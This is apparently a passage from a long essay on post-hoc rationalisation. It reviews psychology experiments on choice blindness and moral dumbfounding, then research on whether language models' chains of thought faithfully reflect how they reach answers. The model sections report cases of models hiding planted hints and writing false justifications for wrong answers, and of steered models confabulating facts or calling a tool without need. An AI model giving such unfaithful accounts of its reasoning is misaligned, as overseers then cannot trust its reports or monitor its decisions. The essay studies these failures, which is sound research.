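*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, reviewed many experiments on how well people can explain their own behaviour. In one, people memorised pairs of words before answering what seemed to be unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the word pairs, learning the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from about 10% to 20%. When asked why Tide had come to mind, people seldom mentioned the word pairs. They said that it was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

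Bortolotti's imaginary shoppers are based on another of the experiments. Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 people which was the best. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and when the experimenters suggested that position might have affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

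Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little access to the processes behind their choices. When asked to explain a choice, people infer a reason from common ideas about why people choose things, much as an onlooker would. Their explanation is right when those ideas happen to fit the case. A person who says she bought an umbrella because it was raining is probably correct, even if she inferred that reason.

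Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, doubts that the stockings experiment is such strong evidence of rationalisation. The experimenters could see the influence of position because they had the choices of all 52 people. A shopper saw one row of stockings once and could not compare her choice with the one she would have made if the order had been different. She could have chosen for reasons and still failed to mention an influence that shows up only in group statistics. He also points out that a psychologist who asks which of four identical pairs is best is asking an impossible question, and that giving and defending an implausible answer may be a rational response.

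His objection weakens the claim about hidden mental processes more than the claim about the explanations. Shoppers who said that their pair was better made were wrong, whatever they could have known about position, because all four pairs were the same. It is less clear how many of them were rationalising and how many were politely playing along. The figures also don't show which shoppers were influenced by position, because about 25% would have taken the rightmost pair even if position had no effect.

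### Defending a choice that someone else has switched

An experiment on this question is more convincing if the experimenters know that a particular person's reasons cannot have produced her choice. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) remark that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no research programme was continuing it. They offer their own method, choice blindness, as a way to do so. People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice, and they often then give reasons for the option they rejected.

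Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some rounds, asked why they had picked it. On three rounds, the experimenter instead handed over the face the person had rejected, using a conjuring trick with a second photograph hidden behind each visible one.

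People noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time. Counting every case in which someone later claimed to have suspected something raised the total to no more than 26%. Swaps between less similar faces were no easier to notice. Some people justified the swapped choice by citing a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had, so it could not have been the reason for their original choice.

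The experimenters also compared the reasons people gave for swapped photographs with those they gave for photographs they had actually chosen, and found no differences in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had confirmed that the effect was real, which counts against the possibility that people noticed the switch but were too embarrassed to mention it.

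If people sound equally confident and detailed when their reasons must be wrong and when they may be right, a listener can't use confidence or detail to tell the two apart. A finer measure might still find a difference. The comparison doesn't establish that people also make up their reasons for choices that nobody has tampered with, because real reasons can sound like invented ones.

The effect occurs with taste and smell as well as with photographs. In 2010 the same research group asked people to choose between two jams, secretly switched the jars and asked them to taste their favourite again. The group also ran the test with the smell of tea. Overall, people noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, which taste very different, they missed at least half.

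Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, argue that some of these people may have been right about what they preferred. They imagine Helena, who picks a blue dress over a grey one because it is brighter. The shop assistant puts the grey dress in her bag by mistake. When Helena finds it at home, she believes that she chose it and tells her flatmate that it is more elegant. On the usual interpretation, which the two philosophers call choice error, Helena is wrong about which dress she chose and invents a preference to match. On the alternative, choice change, her belief that she chose the grey dress has led her to prefer it, so she reports her current preference correctly but doesn't realise that it is new.

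The interpretations make different predictions. If Helena went back to the shop, choice change implies that she would now pick the grey dress. In some later experiments, people did go on to favour the option that the experimenters had secretly given them. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett find choice change most plausible for moral and political attitudes, and do not claim that it explains every case.

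Whether Helena's answer is true also depends on what she means by "why". It is false if she means that elegance led her to the grey dress in the shop, but she may be right if she means that elegance is a good reason to wear it. Either way, she has the order of events backwards, because her belief that she had chosen the dress came before her reasons for choosing it.

### When the first answer is right

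An answer that comes before its reasons can still be correct. The psychologists Bence Bago and Wim De Neys have had people answer the same question twice. The first time, people have only a few seconds and must keep a pattern of dots in memory, which makes it hard to work anything out. They then answer again with no time limit and nothing to remember.

In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents. But the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. Psychologists have often used the problem to illustrate a simple picture of good reasoning, in which people quickly intuit the wrong answer and the few who get it right have stopped to correct themselves.

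Bago and De Neys found that people who finished with the right answer often had it from the start, which is evidence against the view that they usually get there by correcting a wrong first answer. They reported this in 2017 for problems that set logic or statistics against a stereotype or a belief, and in 2019 for the bat-and-ball problem. Some people did correct themselves, but most of those who began with the wrong answer, 10 cents, stayed with it. Bago and De Neys suggest that people may often use reflection to find an explicit justification for an answer that is already correct.

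A quick answer isn't necessarily intuitive. Some participants may have seen the puzzle before, and someone good at arithmetic might work it out within the time limit despite the dots. The time pressure and the memory task make these explanations less likely but don't rule them out. Even if every correct first answer was intuitive, that intuition may have come from years of practice with sums, as Ana's hunches come from years of crashes.

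These results show that whether an answer comes before its reasons does not determine how good either is. Suppose a woman feels that the ball costs 5 cents, then adds this to the bat's price of $1.05 and gets $1.10. Her reason came after her answer, but the addition still checks it, because starting from 10 cents would have given $1.20. She would be rationalising only if she said that the addition had led her to the answer. Someone who defends 10 cents by saying that $1.10 minus a dollar is 10 cents has also found a reason afterwards, but he hasn't checked his answer, because he has left out the condition that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball.

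### Judgements that outlast their reasons

In moral psychology, the best-known evidence that conclusions come before reasons is from a 2000 study by Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy. They interviewed students about stories designed to be offensive but harmless. In one story, a brother and sister on holiday decide to sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students condemned the siblings. When students mentioned the danger of inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception and had not been emotionally harmed. Many students abandoned one reason after another without changing their verdict, and some said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why.

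Haidt called this state moral dumbfounding. In an influential 2001 article, he argued that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people then reason like lawyers defending a client. Schwitzgebel and Ellis ask whether a person would have stayed about as confident without her stated justifications, and these students apparently did.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) challenged that reading of the interviews. Many of the people they tested did not believe that the siblings' night together was harmless, although it was described that way in the story. Someone who thinks the pair took a serious risk has a reason to condemn them, and an interviewer does not answer that reason by repeating that all went well. Others held that incest is wrong in itself, which is also a reason, even if the interviewer would not accept it. Once Royzman and colleagues excluded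 both groups, hardly anyone was left who condemned the act without a reason.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that agreeing with a principle is weak evidence of having relied on it. Many people who endorsed a reason when the researchers offered it had not stated it themselves or did not apply it consistently to other cases. Evans and Wason's 1976 experiment partly supports this reply, since it showed how readily people adopt reasons for a verdict they were given. But failing to state a reason in an interview doesn't prove that it had no influence, because a person can act on a principle for years without being able to put it into words, as most speakers do with the grammar of their own language.

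### From the laboratory to daily life

The evidence that conclusions come before reasons is strongest when the experimenters supplied the conclusion. In the study by Johansson and colleagues, people's reasons for preferring a face they had rejected came after the swap, because they had no such preference before it. When people choose for themselves, as they do on the selection task, researchers infer the order from patterns across many people. The reanalysis by Evans and Ball shows that this inference can go too far, because some people's thinking did help to decide which cards they chose.

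Experiments designed to detect rationalisation are poorly suited to measuring how often it happens in ordinary life. Experimenters offer people identical stockings, or swap photographs by sleight of hand, because false reasons are easy to detect under these conditions, but the conditions are rare in everyday life. The choices also tend to matter little to the people making them. Someone who misses a swap between photographs of two strangers would presumably notice if one of them showed her husband.

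Stafford wrote his commentary in reply to Cushman, whose theory that rationalisation is useful rests on the premise that people do it all the time. He looked up the effect sizes in some of the studies cited for that premise. In 1956 Jack Brehm had people choose between household goods and found that they then rated the chosen item higher relative to the rejected one, by about 0.9 points on an 8-point scale. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) persuaded students to tell someone that a dull task was fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20, apparently because so small a payment gave them no excuse for lying. The largest difference was 1.4 points out of 11. In a 2010 experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people believed they had chosen between holiday destinations when they had chosen blindly, and their ratings moved by about 0.07 points on a 6-point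 scale, or roughly 1%.

Stafford accepts that rationalisation happens, but he complains that psychologists show an effect is greater than zero and then write as though it were large. He also notes that some of the vivid examples come from fiction or from patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, and that most of the experiments measure people at a single time, so they reveal little about how long a rationalisation lasts.

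The small shifts on rating scales are a good reason to doubt that people routinely talk themselves into new attitudes. They are weaker evidence on whether people misreport what caused their choices, which those studies did not measure. A shopper can be wrong about why she picked the pair on the right without liking it any more than before. In the face-choice experiment, which Stafford does not discuss, the effect was large, since people missed at least 74% of the swaps.

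Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, give a little evidence from outside the laboratory. They suggest that people's stated attitudes predict their later behaviour far better than their behaviour predicts the attitudes they later state. If people mostly formed their attitudes to justify what they had already done, their behaviour should strongly predict their later attitudes. But this evidence concerns attitudes too, and a person whose attitudes guide her behaviour may still give the wrong reasons for a particular decision.

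A direct estimate would need many everyday choices whose causes the researchers knew independently. Online shops could come close, because many show products in a random order and can calculate how much a product gains from appearing first. They could ask buyers for their reasons and count how many mention position. Stafford's objection to the stockings experiment would apply here too, because each buyer would have seen only one order and could not know what she would have bought from another.

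## Answers that come before reasoning: experiments with language models

Language models are easier to study than people. A researcher can ask a model the same question two hundred times, reverse the question, change a digit in the model's written reasoning, or read its internal activity before it starts to answer. Researchers have run such experiments since 2023, mostly on models much less capable than those of late 2026. Outsiders can read a model's internal activity only if its developer publishes the weights, which the leading companies rarely do for their best models.

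### Planted hints

Two papers from 2023 introduced methods that researchers still use. Miles Turpin and colleagues worded prompts to push a model towards a particular answer. The model often gave that answer, but its chain of thought offered other reasons and did not mention the push. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a chain of thought short or put a mistake into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it does, the chain of thought mattered to the answer, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

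*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that Lanham's two changes test different things. Cutting the written reasoning short tests whether the model needs it, while adding a mistake tests whether the reasoning constrains what the model writes next, even when it is wrong.

In April 2025, Anthropic reported a test like Turpin's on two early reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not just a matter of brevity. The researchers also trained Claude in settings that rewarded it for picking the wrong answer a hint pointed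 to. It learned to pick that answer on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time and often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

The percentages depend on the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test on models with published internals and found that R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, nearly double Anthropic's figure, though the questions and scoring differed. Two ways of scoring the same responses gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. Which text a reader sees also matters. By a rough keyword count, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, released in 2025, mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

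Newer models, including Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, still follow planted hints. Recent Claude models follow wrong hints less often than older ones, and they disclose using a hint more often when it is wrong than when it is right. But developers show only a summary of the newest models' chain of thought, so outsiders can't compare these models directly with those of 2025.

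Like the influence of position in the stockings experiment, an omitted hint shows that the explanation is incomplete, but the model may still have used some of the reasoning it wrote. In a 2025 study, Anthropic came closer to establishing whether the answer or the reasoning came first by tracing which internal components of its 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to the output. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes cases from that study in which the model made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given. This was visible in the trace but not in the text. For example, if the last step of a problem is to multiply by 5 and the user has suggested that the answer is 4, the model can write 0.8 as the result of the previous step without calculating it, because 0.8 times 5 is 4.

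### The same answer to opposite questions

Ordinary questions don't contain planted hints, so a model could fail these tests and still give accurate explanations in normal use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as whether one film came out later than another, and separately asked the same questions with the two things swapped. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other, so a model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong once.

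They wrote 4,834 such pairs and put them to 15 models from six developers. Each model answered each question ten times, writing out its working. The researchers called a pair unfaithful only if it met three criteria:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On all the questions of that kind, such as those asking which of two books is shorter, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 percentage points.
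- The correct answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean.

The first criterion excludes occasional slips. The other two connect the error to a general bias towards answering yes or no, which does not appear in the model's stated reasoning.

One of their examples involves the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is not, and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the same reasoning should have led it to answer yes, but it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. A reader who saw only one of the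 two responses might find nothing wrong with it.

The rates varied widely:

| Model | Year of release | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 2025 | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 2025 | 0.04% |

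The lowest figure represents two pairs and came from a version of Claude that could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The rate rose slightly when the researchers raised the limit to 64,000. With the higher limit, Claude made up reasons to say yes or no to some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

The test detects a hidden bias only when the bias produces wrong answers, so a model that answers correctly but writes working unrelated to how it reached the answer will pass. A low rate therefore does not show that the rest of the working was faithful. The test may also count some faithful working as unfaithful. Before the researchers removed ambiguous questions, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, and they estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are still ambiguous, which could account for some of the lowest rates.

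Arcuschin and colleagues consider the rival explanation that a question's wording affects which facts a model recalls. If one version of the film question leads the model to recall a wrong release date, it may reason faithfully from that date to a wrong answer. They reply that models sometimes cited the same facts for both questions and changed only the argument. Among the eight models with enough unfaithful pairs to count, this happened in a median of 18% of those pairs. They also found that probes could partly detect a model's lean towards one answer before it began reasoning.

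The researchers' third reply is less convincing. They argue that a model appears to be choosing facts to suit its answer when it gets a fact right for one question and wrong for the reverse. But faulty recall would produce the same pattern, because their criteria select pairs where the model does well on one question and badly on the other. Only the facts changed in a median of 52% of unfaithful pairs, and faulty recall remains a plausible explanation for many of those.

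The researchers also looked for gaps in the working that six models wrote for correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which positive integers *n* there are positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* such that 2*a*^*n* + 3*b*^*n* = 4*c*^*n*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found that *n* = 1 works and tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger *n*. The answer is correct, but one failed attempt does not prove it.

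When asked in a separate conversation to assess such steps, the strongest models classed their own as clearly illogical. On problems where the researchers had confirmed a shortcut, 65% of new attempts also contained one, compared with 18.8% normally. Something other than the written argument must have led to these answers, though not necessarily a settled belief. A model may have guessed that a competition problem has a small, tidy answer. For all three developers in this experiment, the reasoning model took fewer shortcuts than the ordinary one.

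### Reading an answer before the working starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to measure how much of a model's answer is already present before it starts reasoning. They studied five small 2024 models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism or whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:" and the probes read the model's activity at the final colon.

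They scored a probe by how well it separated the questions that the model went on to answer yes from those it went on to answer no. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random question from the first group above a random one from the second, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. These are the averages across the five models:

| Task | Accuracy without working | Accuracy with working | Probe score |
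|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 86% | 86% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a statement about sport is plausible | 72% | 82% | 0.91 |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.75 |

On the first two tasks, writing out the working barely improved accuracy, and the probes could predict the answer almost perfectly before the working began. On logical deduction, working helped and the answers were much harder to predict. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models computed those answers while writing. But the benefit of working was only loosely related to how predictable the answers were. Working helped about as much with sport as with deduction, yet the probes predicted the sport answers far more accurately. On deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from working, rising from 65% to 90%, and its answers were also the easiest to predict.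 A probe may sometimes detect an initial leaning that the working usually confirms and occasionally overturns.

The researchers also replaced the working with an ellipsis, which changed no more than 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They then substituted working that they had edited to imply the opposite answer, and this changed between 52% and 78% of answers on the anachronism task. The models didn't need working to spot an anachronism, but misleading working often changed the answer they would otherwise have given. Cox and colleagues add that a model which ignores a mistake in its working and gives the right answer anyway may be doing what its users want, even though this makes the working unfaithful.

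### Pushing the answer and watching the reasons change

Cox and colleagues next steered the models along the direction the probes had found. This flipped answers more often than equally strong pushes in random directions at right angles to it. The reasoning that the steered models wrote showed two faults. One was confabulation, in which the model stated something false that supported the new answer. For example, a model that had correctly answered a question about the footballer Lionel Messi wrote, when steered towards yes, that Messi is a basketball player. The other was non-entailment, in which the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and asked whether it was plausible that they were. When steered, it repeated that limes were the cheapest but concluded that the statement was implausible.

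The researchers had another model, GPT-5-mini, classify the reasoning behind the flipped answers. In a random sample of 200, it found 47 cases of confabulation and 40 of non-entailment. In another 108, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them. Steering therefore often damaged the reasoning as a whole, and more so when it was stronger.

Faithful reasoning from corrupted facts would explain the Messi example but not the limes example, where the model had the right fact and contradicted it. But the researchers kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may have changed that answer directly rather than through an earlier commitment. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. Their results show that a direction present before the reasoning can change the answer, but not how much it determines the answer without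 steering.

Steering had little effect on the one reasoning model they tried, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (2025), although a probe could still predict the model's answers about anachronisms well, with a score above 0.9.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models from 2025, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied a model's decision to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. On two sets of test questions, a probe predicted the decision before the model produced its first reasoning token, with scores above 0.9 for both models. The probe's accuracy fell early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. Its first prediction matched its last more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision.

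Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the questions. Steering in an unrelated direction flipped none. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model's reasoning and reply both state that the tool can't play music. With steering, the reasoning starts with the same observation, but then suggests that the user may want the song and that the volume tool may be the way to play it. The model then sets the volume to 100.

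Two judging models classified how Qwen3-4B's reasoning had changed. When the researchers steered it towards using a tool on one set of questions, the judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the flipped decisions. In 53 of these, the model had invented a fact, a setting or a user's wish to justify the call. Steering it away from a tool more often made it hesitate. Without steering, it called the search tool at once when asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton. With steering, it wrote nearly three times as much, questioned whether it needed to know the state, and then asked for more information.

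Writing out the reasoning may have helped produce some of these flips. With the strongest push towards a tool, Qwen3-4B changed 62% of its decisions on one set of questions when it wrote out its reasoning and 29% when it did not. If the reasoning had no effect on the decisions, leaving it out should have made little difference. But written reasoning also gives the researchers more tokens at which to apply the push, which could explain part of the gap.

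The abstract of *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a similar effect in three families of models. The models encode whether each answer option seems correct near the end of that option's text, before they produce any working. Strengthening this signal for a chosen option made the models confabulate support for it. The researchers found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that require step-by-step mathematics.

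### Easy recall and hard science

Steering shows what can change an answer. To see when an answer normally settles, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed two larger reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, through their working. They used three methods at each point:

- A probe predicted the final answer from the model's internal activity.
- The researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.
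- A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the working so far and said which answer it had reached, if any.

If the first two methods succeed well before the third, the model has an answer it has not yet revealed. *Reasoning Theater* calls the model's working "performative" in such cases. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, explains in a plain-language summary that the word is not meant to suggest deception.

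The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For each set, they measured the gap between how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose during the working. A gap near zero means that the text kept pace with the model's internal state.

| Model | Gap on recall questions | Gap on hard science questions |
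|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The difference between easy and hard questions was large for R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, whose written reasoning was still partly performative on the science questions.

Two of R1's responses show the contrast. In the first, about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90% before the working began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. The second was about what a short line of Python 3 code would print. R1 at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, an earlier version of the programming language, and the probability the probe gave that answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions.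 The probe's prediction then switched, and so did R1's answer.

Both questions came from the recall set, so the set a question belongs to is only a rough guide to what it requires. In 215 of 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence in R1's eventual answer was at least 90% from start to finish. R1 wrote phrases like "wait" or "aha" about half as often per step in these responses as in the others. Such phrases are therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but they did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, so a reader can't use them to tell exactly when the answer changed.

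The probe could also save time. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they saved about 68% of the tokens on recall questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. According to Goodfire, the same rule saved only 33% of the tokens on the science questions, with no loss of accuracy.

### Deciding whether to refuse

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026), Ri, Panigrahi and Arora reported that reasoning models usually decide early whether to refuse a dangerous request, even though the decision may require weighing the request's wording against the model's rules. They tested four mid-sized models from 2025, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B, on thousands of harmful and harmless requests. A probe of the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning predicted whether it would refuse, with scores between 0.84 and 0.95, while the word itself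 was a poor predictor.

The researchers then cut the working off at various points and had the model produce several final responses from each. When they kept at least the first fifth of the working, the responses nearly always agreed. That first fifth may still have determined the answer. The probe's success suggests that much of the decision was made even earlier, but the probe was wrong often enough that some deliberation may have taken place.

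Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought switched from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse. To measure the effect of a switch, the researchers generated a hundred final responses from the text before it and a hundred from the text after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect. The rest usually moved the response in the direction the text implied.

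Turning reasoning on left the usual response to at least 70% of requests unchanged, and it did not make any of the models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models complied more with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. The researchers point out that an early decision isn't necessarily bad, since some requests are plainly dangerous or plainly harmless. It is more troubling that reasoning didn't consistently improve the responses, because it is supposed to help with the unclear cases.

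### When the test changes the mechanism

Many of these experiments interfere with the model. Suppose Ana is adding up a column of figures and a colleague secretly changes one of her subtotals. If she still gets the right total, she may have already known it, or she may have noticed the wrong subtotal and worked around it. In the second case, she would have relied on the subtotal if he had left it alone. *Schrödinger’s CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that this happens in language models, which makes experiments that edit a chain of thought harder to interpret.

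Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers. The model can often do this without writing out the steps, but it normally includes them. For 111 + 435, it writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed one number in these steps and checked whether the next result changed to match. For example, if they replaced 511 with 611 in the second sum, a model that relied on that number should write 641.

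When a number in its working was altered, the model followed the change 39.3% of the time on average across five kinds of step in 256 problems. Even when it only had to copy the total from its working into its answer, it copied the altered total about half the time and gave the original total otherwise. The usual interpretation is that the model often did not get its answer from its working.

When the researchers let the model continue freely after a change, it usually pointed out the error and corrected it. They labelled 60 of these continuations by hand:

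| What the model did | Share of continuations |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Followed the error to a wrong total | 3.3% |
| Added an odd step that led back to the right total | 10.0% |
| Ignored the error and gave the right total anyway | 13.3% |

The odd steps look like rationalisation on a small scale. In the sum 252 + 175, the researchers changed a 100 to a 500, and the model wrote 252 + 500 − 325, which gives the correct 427. The corrections are harder to interpret, because the model may have checked the sum and found the error, or it may already have had the right total and corrected whatever disagreed with it.

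Kang and colleagues suspected that the edits themselves were changing how the model worked. They examined attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to computing the next one. They recorded the model's attention on 20 other, unedited sums, then edited a number in the original problems and forced the model to use the recorded attention. On the second addition step, it now followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1% when its attention was free to change. As a control, they forced it to use attention recorded from edited sums, and it followed the altered number only 14.7% of the time. The increase therefore depended on using attention from unedited sums, not just on fixing the attention.

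Most likely, the model normally relies on the earlier number at this step but shifts its attention away when the number looks wrong. A researcher who saw only the 21.1% would conclude that the step had little effect on the result. Results from the model's layers fit this explanation. When the researchers altered its internal activity in the middle layers, the model tended to follow the false number. It mostly kept the original result when they altered earlier layers, perhaps because later layers could still compensate. It also mostly kept the original result when they altered later layers, where the result may already have been fixed.

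Forcing a model to use borrowed attention is also an intervention, and it could activate a path that the model rarely uses, so the 73.3% does not measure how the model behaves without interference. The experiment also covered only one model and one simple task, and the effect was weaker at most other steps. Still, it gives a reason to distrust low figures from editing experiments, including Lanham's method and the substitution test that Cox and colleagues used, because a model may rely on its working more than these tests indicate. Steering could mislead in the other direction, by producing rationalisations that the model would seldom write on its own.

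Probes that only read a model's activity avoid this problem, but they can't show whether the model uses what they read. A result is more convincing when methods with different weaknesses agree. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) runs an internal intervention and a standard test of the text on the same questions to measure how much their results disagree.

### Where the working does work

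The methods agree most clearly that models do less post-hoc reasoning on harder tasks. Cox and colleagues could predict answers almost perfectly on tasks where working added little accuracy, but much less well on logical deduction. The probe and the outside reader improved together when R1 answered hard science questions, and models steered towards a multiple-choice option showed less post-hoc reasoning on step-by-step mathematics. Not all of these comparisons rely on editing the working, so the problem Kang and colleagues identified can't explain the whole pattern.

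A likely explanation is that a model does only a limited amount of computation for each token. Its written reasoning can be redundant when this computation is enough to reach the answer, but not when the problem needs a longer sequence of steps.

How difficult a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues compared R1 with smaller models trained to imitate it and found that the larger models tended to have their answers ready earlier on the same recall questions. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes research in which models relied more on their working when the problem needed more computation and when developers had trained them specifically to reason. Larger models without that training tended to bypass their working.

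Some hard questions do not fit the pattern. In Anthropic's hint experiment, the models were less likely to admit using a hint when the question was harder, but the hint had given them an answer, so they did not need to work it out. Claude could likewise guess the answer to the Putnam problem without being able to prove it. The pattern depends on whether the model can get its answer without working it out, and a hint or a guessable answer may make that as easy for a hard question as for a simple one.

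Even when a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, that chain of thought may be incomplete. A model can write out every step of a loan repayment calculation and still leave out why it used a particular interest rate. The evidence supports trusting the chain of thought more as a record of the calculation than as a full account of what influenced the answer.

The newest models in the probing and steering experiments date from 2025, and more capable models can probably answer more questions without step-by-step reasoning. A model from late 2026 may simply recall the answer to a science question that R1 had to reason through, and it could then write equally careful reasoning after its answer was already fixed.

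## Why a fluent explanation is taken for a check

People who read a careful chain of thought, or listen to Ana's three reasons, often decide whether to test the conclusion by how the explanation feels. A good explanation brings a satisfying sense that its parts fit together. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that this feeling leads people to accept an explanation and stop looking for a better one.

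### The feeling of understanding

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) treats understanding as an ability. An engineer who understands a server can say what would happen if it had less memory or twice the traffic, and she can often repair it when it fails. The more of these questions she can answer, the better she understands it. The sense of understanding, the feeling of having grasped something, often accompanies this ability, but a person can have either without the other. Ana may feel that she understands the crash and still be wrong about whether the old version would have kept running through the night.

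Ylikoski, drawing on the psychologist Frank Keil, describes the feeling of understanding as a signal to stop searching. Nobody has time to understand a server completely, so even a fallible sign that one knows enough to act is useful.

People can also mistake the feeling that an explanation makes sense for a check. Replaying the night's traffic would take Ana five minutes, and she would learn nothing until the end. The feeling that the release explains everything comes immediately and without effort. Coherence is easier to judge than truth, so a person who notices that an explanation is coherent may believe she has found out that it is true. Psychologists call this kind of swap attribute substitution. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that it also makes people overrate their knowledge of machines. When asked how a device works, they may consider only whether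 they could operate it.

Skipping a check can seem sensible to the person who skips it. Suppose that acting on a wrong explanation would waste three hours of Ana's time. A five-minute test that reliably exposed the error would be worth running whenever the chance of error was above 5/180, or about 3%. If the explanation makes her feel 99% sure, she will think the test is a waste of time. But if explanations like hers are wrong half the time, skipping the test saves her five minutes and wastes an hour and a half on average.

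### When fluency is a fair guide

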